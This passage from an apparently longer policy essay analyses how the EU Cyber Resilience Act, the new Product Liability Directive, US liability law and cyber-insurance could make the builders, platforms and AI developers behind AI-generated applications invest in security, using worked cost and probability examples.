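In the earlier example, a donor could afford to install a repair at only 40 of the 10,000 firms that used a component. If all 10,000 firms sold products containing the component, the Act would give each a legal reason to install the repair at its own expense. The duty to share repairs would also help a volunteer maintainer who has no time to write them. But the volunteer might receive hundreds of reports of the same fault, and maintainers already struggle with the reports they get.

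Under the Act, the Commission may set up voluntary attestation programmes, in which a manufacturer, a user or a government pays for a security check of an open-source component. This is more efficient because one good check could serve every firm that uses the component, as in the best-shot rule. Firms could still wait for someone else to pay for it.

These duties wouldn't have applied to Equifax's forgotten web application, because Equifax ran it rather than selling it as a product. Software that an employee builds for colleagues is outside the Act for the same reason. Under the weakest-link model this is a serious omission, because a company network is one of the places the model fits best.

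### How the Act compares with due care

Varian's negligence rule makes careless parties pay after a failure, whereas the Act lets authorities intervene before anyone has been harmed. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend on a victim finding out which of thirty applications leaked a phone number. The Act requires stronger protection where the risk is greater, as a sensible due-care standard would, so a clinic's app needs more protection than a workshop's stock list.

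The Act makes less allowance for differences in makers' costs than Varian's standard does. That standard balances everyone's benefits against everyone's costs, including the costs of builders who find security expensive. Under the Act, a maker who can't read code must reach the same result as one with a security team, although the paperwork can be simpler for small firms.

Another difference is that the Act places the duty mainly on whoever markets the product. The company that markets a camera is also the least-cost avoider, but for the physiotherapist's app that may well be the platform that wrote the database rules. The Act gives her a reason to choose a safer platform, but it doesn't require the platform to make its customers' apps secure.

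The case for the Act is therefore strongest for connected devices. The Act sets a common minimum for home and office equipment across the EU, so a careful camera maker no longer has to compete with one that saves money by skipping updates. National governments can't add stricter security requirements for selling the same products, though they and other buyers can demand more from the products they buy.

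For ordinary software, the minimum depends on makers judging their own work correctly. In most of the failures that Deng and colleagues audited, neither the agent nor the builder identified what the application needed. Such a builder could sign an incorrect declaration of conformity in good faith. The agent that left out the access rule could also write a convincing risk assessment for the same application.

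Products that comply carry the CE mark, which shows that the maker declares that they meet EU rules. One difficulty in the weakest-link model is that outsiders can't see how much care went into a program, and the mark could in principle help with this. But if 600 of 1,000 apps are secure and all 1,000 makers sign the declaration, an app with the mark still has a 60% chance of being secure. If outside assessors rejected nine out of ten insecure apps and passed all the secure ones, the chance would be 94%.

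Inspections after sale could make self-assessment more reliable, but they would have to be frequent. Suppose complying costs a small maker 5,000 over five years, and an inspector who finds an insecure app imposes a fine of 50,000. If inspectors check one app in 1,000 each year, a maker that doesn't comply would pay an average of 250 in fines over five years, so it has little financial reason to comply. Inspectors would need to check about one app in 50 each year for the expected fine to match the cost of complying.

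Seyfferth (2026), in *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz*, reports that a German draft law would give the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, 141 posts for its role as supervisor. If each person examined one product a week, they could check about 7,000 a year, or one in 50 of about 350,000 products. They will also have other work, such as handling fault reports and helping firms. Authorities elsewhere in the EU will share the load, and sensible inspectors will choose risky products over random ones. An obscure phone app will probably still have only a small chance of being inspected.

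### What small makers and industry object to

The cost of complying is mostly the same whether a product has 50 customers or 50,000. If the physiotherapist spends two hours a month on security at €40 an hour, five years of support will cost her €4,800. With 500 sales at €3, that is more than three times what the app earned. With 50,000 sales, it is less than 10 cents a customer. A maker with few sales may therefore stop selling in the EU, and customers may lose a useful product that posed little risk.

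The Commission has tried to reduce these costs. Its guidance contains 67 practical examples and focuses particularly on small firms. Authorities can't fine these firms for missing the first deadline for reporting a fault. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the German government plans training for small firms and open-source maintainers, and a test centre where makers can try out the requirements.

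AI also weakens the cost objection for AI-built software. A platform could cheaply offer thousands of makers automated audits and hardening instructions like those Deng and colleagues tested. Makers would still need an expert to judge the results, but they might need hours of the expert's time instead of weeks. If a maker leaves the market because it won't do even that much, the loss to customers is easier to accept.

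Larger firms complain more about a lack of preparation. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, says companies are preparing for December 2027 without harmonised standards, certification procedures or clear rules on supervision, and could lose access to the market if they make mistakes. If the EU doesn't list the main standards by 11 December 2026, Bitkom wants two years between their publication and their first application.

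This is a good argument for giving more time to makers of class I products, who might otherwise all need outside assessors at once. It is much weaker for ordinary apps, whose makers can already assess themselves and don't need a finished European standard to know that strangers shouldn't be able to read a customer's records. A general delay would also let makers sell more devices under the old rules, some of which would stay in homes and offices for years.

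### The first months of fault reporting

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send an initial assessment within 72 hours of learning about the attack, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, says makers must also report severe security incidents, with the final report due a month after the 72-hour one. ENISA runs the online platform that passes each report to the relevant national response teams. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duty includes products that were on sale before December 2027.

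A maker that reports an attack can warn many others, especially when their products share a component. Without a reporting requirement, the first firm to notice an attack would have little reason to tell its competitors. Reporting can therefore provide a public good even when the makers have nothing else in common.

Many firms seem to have been unprepared. Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), published the day before the duty began, found that only three in ten companies were ready. Bitkom wants more time for its members, so it has an interest in showing how hard the Act is to meet. But official preparations were also behind schedule. Seyfferth reported in November that Germany had missed two deadlines. According to Table.Media's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an association of electrical manufacturers had already called the resources planned for German supervision insufficient.

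The German government gave an early official account of the Act's implementation in an answer to a parliamentary question, which the Bundestag's *Umsetzung des 'Cyber Resilience Act'* (2026) announced on 24 November. According to heise online's summary a week later, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting process is running, but there are still problems with testing bodies and capacity. This is mildly encouraging about the Act's administration, but it isn't evidence that makers are repairing faults sooner, and it would be surprising if anyone could show that after less than three months.

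Counts of reports will be hard to interpret, even when more of them are available. The 24-hour deadline starts only when a maker becomes aware of an attack, so a maker that never looks for attacks will rarely have to report one. A rise in reports could mean more attacks or more careful makers. The platform also opened without a field for when a maker learned that attackers were exploiting a vulnerability, so its records alone can't show who met the deadline. Adding that field and publishing the time from first report to repair would make the data much more useful.

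### What a voluntary code can add

Britain has chosen a lighter approach to software sold to businesses. Its voluntary Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, sets out 14 principles for vendors. They include testing software before release, making it secure by default, and giving customers at least a year's notice before support ends. Vendors that ignore the code face no fine.

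Vendors that adopt such a code probably already take some care. Their extra effort would still help everyone under the total-effort rule, but it would do little under the weakest-link rule, because security then depends on the vendor that makes the least effort, and that vendor can decline to take part.

A code of practice can have more effect when customers require it. If a hospital buys only from vendors that follow the code, and checks their evidence, a careless vendor has to improve or lose the sale. The hospital can set the same condition for a web-only service, which the EU Act would generally not cover. But this works only if the buyer has staff to check the evidence and brings enough business to influence the vendor. The physiotherapist's patients have neither, and an employee who builds a tool for colleagues has no buyer to set conditions.

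## Liability and insurance: who pays after a breach

A physiotherapist's patients can't check how secure her exercise app is before they use it, but the law may let them claim compensation if a breach harms them. The prospect of paying compensation gives builders a reason to take care even without inspections. The strength of that incentive depends on how much they expect to pay, which may be far less than the harm.

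### The EU's new rules on defective products

EU law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products since the 1980s, whether or not they were careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the old rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it in a browser. It therefore covers a web-only version of the physiotherapist's app, which the Cyber Resilience Act would generally leave out. The Directive applies even if she charges nothing, provided she supplies the app as part of a commercial activity. As under the Act, she counts as the manufacturer even though an AI agent wrote the code.

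The Directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who maintains a free calendar component is therefore not liable if it is defective, but a company that builds the component into a commercial product is liable for the harm the defect causes.

Only individuals can claim, and only for some kinds of loss:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
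- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work

If a stranger deletes a patient's exercise diary, the patient can claim the cost of restoring it under the Directive, unless it can be restored from a backup for free. If the stranger copies the diary instead, the leak falls under data protection law, not the Directive. The Directive also doesn't cover a purely financial loss on its own, such as a bill that a thief runs up with a stolen key.

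### Where the rules are strict

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the general public can expect, given the product's likely uses and users and the cybersecurity requirements that apply. A vulnerability can be a defect. A warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe, so a notice telling patients to use the app at their own risk wouldn't protect the physiotherapist.

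Once a claimant has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, the maker has to pay, however hard it tried to avoid the problem and even if it can't read code. The maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, but this is judged by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not by what the maker knew. A missing login check would never qualify. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes, and neither a contract nor national law can cap it.

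Makers also remain responsible for as long as they can supply updates. If a lack of security updates makes the software unsafe, the maker can't defend itself by showing that it was safe when first sold. A customer who carelessly fails to install an available update may receive less compensation. With a web application, the builder installs updates for everyone, so compensation will rarely be reduced for this reason.

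The defect test resembles Varian's due-care standard in one respect: a builder whose product is as safe as people can expect owes nothing, even if attackers get in. This avoids the full compensation that makes strict liability fail under the weakest-link rule. However, the test is based on the product rather than the builder's effort or costs, so it makes no allowance for builders who find security expensive. It also does little for a shared company network, because companies can't claim for their own losses.

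### Easier proof

Victims usually know little about how a program works, but once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. For AI-built software, this could include the builder's conversation with the agent. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, agents that delivered insecure code sometimes warned of the risk, and such a warning would help a claimant show what was wrong.

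If the maker fails to hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a claimant once the Act's main duties apply, though generally not a patient harmed by a web-only app. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

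### Which countries have adopted the Directive

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Another 12 states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

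Slovakia has since finished, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). In late November the tracker still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished, so at least five of the 27 member states still had work to do. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. In a state that is late, a victim will generally have to rely on older national law, because individuals can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private business. Bulgaria's draft would close this gap by applying retroactively.

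Applications already on the market stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them. Adding medical notes to an exercise timer could count as a substantial modification, because it changes the product's purpose and creates a new risk. An AI agent can make such a change in an afternoon, so some older applications may come under the new rules sooner than their builders expect.

### The United States

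American law leaves much more to contracts. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, explains that the United States has no general law on the cybersecurity of products, only rules for particular sectors and the possibility of lawsuits. Software companies often use their contracts to limit what they owe. A customer who pays $300 a year and accepts terms that cap liability at a year's fees will usually recover no more than $300 of a $50,000 loss.

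Someone who never accepted the terms can sue for negligence, but has to show that the builder owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the harm. Many American courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A person whose phone number has leaked may have no loss to show until somebody misuses it.

Public authorities can act when individual victims can't. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including breaking their security promises. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities over its breach. That minimum is less than $4 for each of the roughly 148 million people affected, but the total is big enough for a large company to take seriously. The agency has limited staff, though, and is unlikely to bring a similar case against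 a salesperson whose AI-built software leaks a client list.

The Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy of March 2023 called for a law that would hold software makers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions and bar them from avoiding that liability by contract. Two and a half years later, Kemper wrote that liability had still done less to improve software than some had hoped. Kemper also doubted that customers would push software makers to improve security, because they can't judge how secure a product is and often care more about other features.

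### One breach under both systems

The educational application that Taimur Khan examined in February 2026 exposed 18,697 user records and let strangers bypass its login. Suppose an attacker had found these flaws first, a company had run the application commercially, and it had reached the market after the new EU rules began to apply.

| What the attacker does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
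| Copies a student's email address | No claim under the Directive, but possibly one under data protection law | Hard to claim without evidence of misuse or cost |
| Deletes a student's only copy of an essay | The Directive covers the cost of restoring it | Depends on the terms the student accepted and on proof of negligence |
| Deletes a teacher's lesson plans | No claim under the Directive, because the teacher uses them for work | Depends mainly on the contract |
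| Publishes private messages, making a student ill | The Directive covers medically recognised illness, if the student can show the link | A negligence claim is possible but difficult |

The EU gives victims more protection in this example, but much of it comes from data protection law. Under that law, a company that breaks the rules on handling personal data must compensate people for the harm unless it proves it was not responsible. The EU's highest court has accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. These rules matter more than the Directive for the open databases at Lovable's showcased sites, at Moltbook and in the applications that RedAccess found, where the main danger was that strangers could copy personal information.

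### Why builders may not pay for the harm they cause

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the breach costs each of the 18,697 users €20, or about €374,000 in total, and that the law recognises all of this loss. Suppose also that a €1,000 security review would have cut the chance of the breach from 5% to 1%. The review would have reduced the expected loss by about €15,000, so somebody should have paid for it.

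A builder with only €10,000 can't lose more than that, so the review saves them only €400 on average and isn't worth buying. The Directive lets states compensate victims when the responsible company is insolvent, although Slovakia chose not to set up such a scheme. A scheme would help victims, but it wouldn't give a poor builder any more reason to take care.

When each user loses little, even a rich builder has less reason to do the review. Few students would spend €100 on a legal claim worth €20. Users can share the cost through a group action, which Wolf Theiss reports requires at least 10 consumers in the Czech Republic and 50 in Austria. Both countries require people to opt in. If 5% of the users joined, the builder would owe €18,700 instead of €374,000, and the review would save only €748, so a rich builder would skip it too.

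Victims may also be unable to tell who harmed them. Suppose someone has given a phone number to thirty applications and three of them have leaked it. If those three are equally likely to be the source of a fraudulent call, there is a one-in-three chance that any given one is responsible, which may not satisfy a court even under the easier rules of proof. Naghizadeh and Liu consider the difficulty of proving the cause a major drawback of using liability to improve security. The cause is easier to establish when an essay disappears from the only application that held it. The Directive therefore covers data losses, which are fairly easy to trace, and leaves out leaks, which are often much harder to trace.

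The Directive doesn't cover some of the worst harm. When hijacked cameras knock a company's website offline, the company can't claim for its lost sales. The Directive would therefore not have made camera makers pay for most of the damage that Mirai caused. Minimum security requirements before sale deal with this kind of harm better, because they don't depend on a victim who can sue.

### Whether platforms and AI developers should pay

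A platform is the least-cost avoider for faults it can detect automatically, and it usually has more money than the builders who use it. If it had to pay for the harm in the example, it would spend €1,000 to save €15,000.

Platforms currently try to leave the risk with builders. Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. In the EU, such a term can't block an injured person's claim under the Directive if the platform itself counts as a manufacturer. A court might decide that the platform's database and login system are components of the application, and the victim could then claim from either the platform or the builder.

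The maker of a component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. A platform might argue that the builder's requests were such instructions. The audit by Deng and colleagues suggests that this defense would often fail, since they attributed more than half of the vulnerabilities to security rules that nobody had mentioned.

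The liability of AI developers is less clear. The Directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, but it classes "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. A developer whose model only wrote the code could argue that it supplied no part of the application. This argument is weaker for a platform that also runs the database. No court has yet decided the question.

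There are good reasons not to make platforms pay for everything. A builder who never has to pay has little reason to answer carefully when the platform asks who should have access. Builders who cause no harm would also bear some of the cost. Suppose one application in 100 creates €300 of expected liability and the others create none. A platform that can't tell which one it is has to charge €3 per application. If it can tell, it may refuse to host risky applications, such as those for clinics. Some builders would then move to their own servers, where nobody scans their applications.

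Liability should probably follow the division suggested earlier for open databases, with the platform liable for faults that a reasonable automatic check would have caught and the builder liable for wrong answers about access. A platform that ran good checks would owe nothing for faults they couldn't detect. The case against an AI developer that supplies only the model is weaker, because the developer often can't see or repair the finished application. The case is stronger if the developer knows that its model keeps making the same dangerous mistake and does nothing.

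### How insurance could raise the floor

Insurance can give a poor builder more incentive to pay for the review. If the builder with €10,000 had to insure against the full €374,000, a premium that just covered the average loss would be €18,700 without the review and €3,740 with it. The review would then clearly be worth its price. But €3,740 may be more than the application earns, in which case the builder might take it down.

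Insurers may also have a reason to help the weakest member of a network. Pal and Golubchik (2011), in *Pricing and Investments in Internet Security*, model a group in which an infection that reaches one user spreads to all the others. If p_i is the chance that user i's own protection fails, the chance that everyone is infected is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Suppose nine users each have a 5% chance of failure, the tenth has a 50% chance, and an infection costs each of them 100. The chance that at least one fails and infects the whole group is 68%. Reducing the tenth user's risk to 5% would lower it to 40% and cut the group's expected losses by 284. An insurer that covered all ten would gain by paying anything up to 284 for this. If it covered only the tenth user, it would save just 28, because the rest of the benefit would go to the other users' insurers. Pal and Golubchik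 assume that one insurer covers everybody. A platform could come close to this by buying a single policy for all the applications it hosts.

Insurance can also make people less careful. Suppose a builder would lose €10,000 in a breach, and a €300 check would cut the chance of one from 5% to 1%. Without insurance, the check saves €400 on average and is worth buying. With full cover at a fixed premium, it saves the builder nothing. If the insurer can see whether the builder has run the check, it can restore the incentive by lowering the premium from €500 to €100 for builders who have. If it can't, it has to leave at least €7,500 of the loss with the builder to make the check worthwhile. This is consistent with Pal and Golubchik's finding that partial cover works best when insurers lack information about their customers.

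Insurers that can't tell who is careful also attract riskier customers. Naghizadeh and Liu note that people with higher risks tend to seek more cover, which raises the price for everyone else. Automatic scans could help with both problems, since an insurer could ask the platform for the results and refuse to cover an application with an open database.

Claims records can mislead insurers about which safeguards to require, because the firms that buy a safeguard may already be more careful than those that don't. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 4% of careless firms make a claim, and all the careful firms but none of the careless ones buy a particular scanner. Firms with the scanner would be 75% less likely to make a claim, even if it did nothing. An insurer could test the scanner better by requiring it from a fixed date, then comparing claims from firms that renewed their policies just before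 that date with claims from those that renewed just after. This comparison would still leave out harm to customers who never made a claim.

AI tools repeat the same mistakes in many applications, which creates a further problem for insurers. An insurer might hold 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a €5,000 claim. If the risks are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If every application has the same fault, there might be a 1% chance that all 10,000 customers claim at once, costing €50 million. The average annual cost is €500,000 in both cases, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second and may exclude such events from its policies. In 2011, Pal and Golubchik gave risks that strike many customers together as one reason for the slow growth of cyber-insurance.

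An insurer's conditions affect only people who want insurance. A salesperson building an application alone may not realise that holding a client list is a risk worth insuring. Even businesses that have noticed an attack may see little need for cover, since the median British firm put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0. Voluntary insurance therefore tends to miss the builders whose security most needs to improve. Including cover in the platform's subscription would reach them, and so would legally requiring insurance for applications that hold sensitive records such as medical notes.

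The new EU rules may increase demand for insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover data loss and psychological injury. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance when it evaluates the Directive, but the first evaluation isn't due until December 2030.

### Whether rewards change how people code

Premium discounts will improve security only if builders respond to them. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a small reward on 84 software engineering students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. The reward was course points, not money, although the paper's subtitle refers to "micropayments".

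The students worked in 14 teams, each building a multiplayer game for Android phones in three stages. Eight teams could earn bonus points for reducing the number of problems that three security scanners found per line of code. The other six could earn the same number of points for general code quality. The full bonus could raise a student's mark by one grade. Every team received scan reports on both security and code quality, so the experiment tested the effect of the bonus rather than the effect of the information in the reports.

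The teams with the security bonus had a median of five flagged problems per 100 lines, compared with eight for the others. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but not after Rass and colleagues adjusted for project stage and whether the code ran on the phone or the server.

The first-stage results raise a more serious doubt. Neither group could earn a bonus at that point, yet the estimated difference between them was already about as large as it was later. The students knew a bonus was coming, so those in the security-bonus group may have taken more care from the beginning. The groups may also have differed for some other reason, such as their instructors, only one of whom taught both groups.

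Rass and colleagues also see evidence of greater effort in the server code, where problem density at one stage averaged 4.9 times that of the previous stage with the security bonus and 2.7 times without it. But by their definition, a ratio above 1 means the code got worse, so these averages suggest the opposite. The difference was not significant.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that rewards reduce scanner warnings, and weaker evidence that they prevent breaches. The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the flagged problems, some of which concerned code quality rather than security. A vibe coder who is offered a discount might tell the agent to clear the warnings. That would help if the scanner had found a missing database rule, but not if the rule existed and gave the wrong people access.

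A platform could run a much larger test at little cost. It could offer a random half of its builders a month's discount for passing a scan, then pay security researchers to try to break into a sample of applications from both halves.
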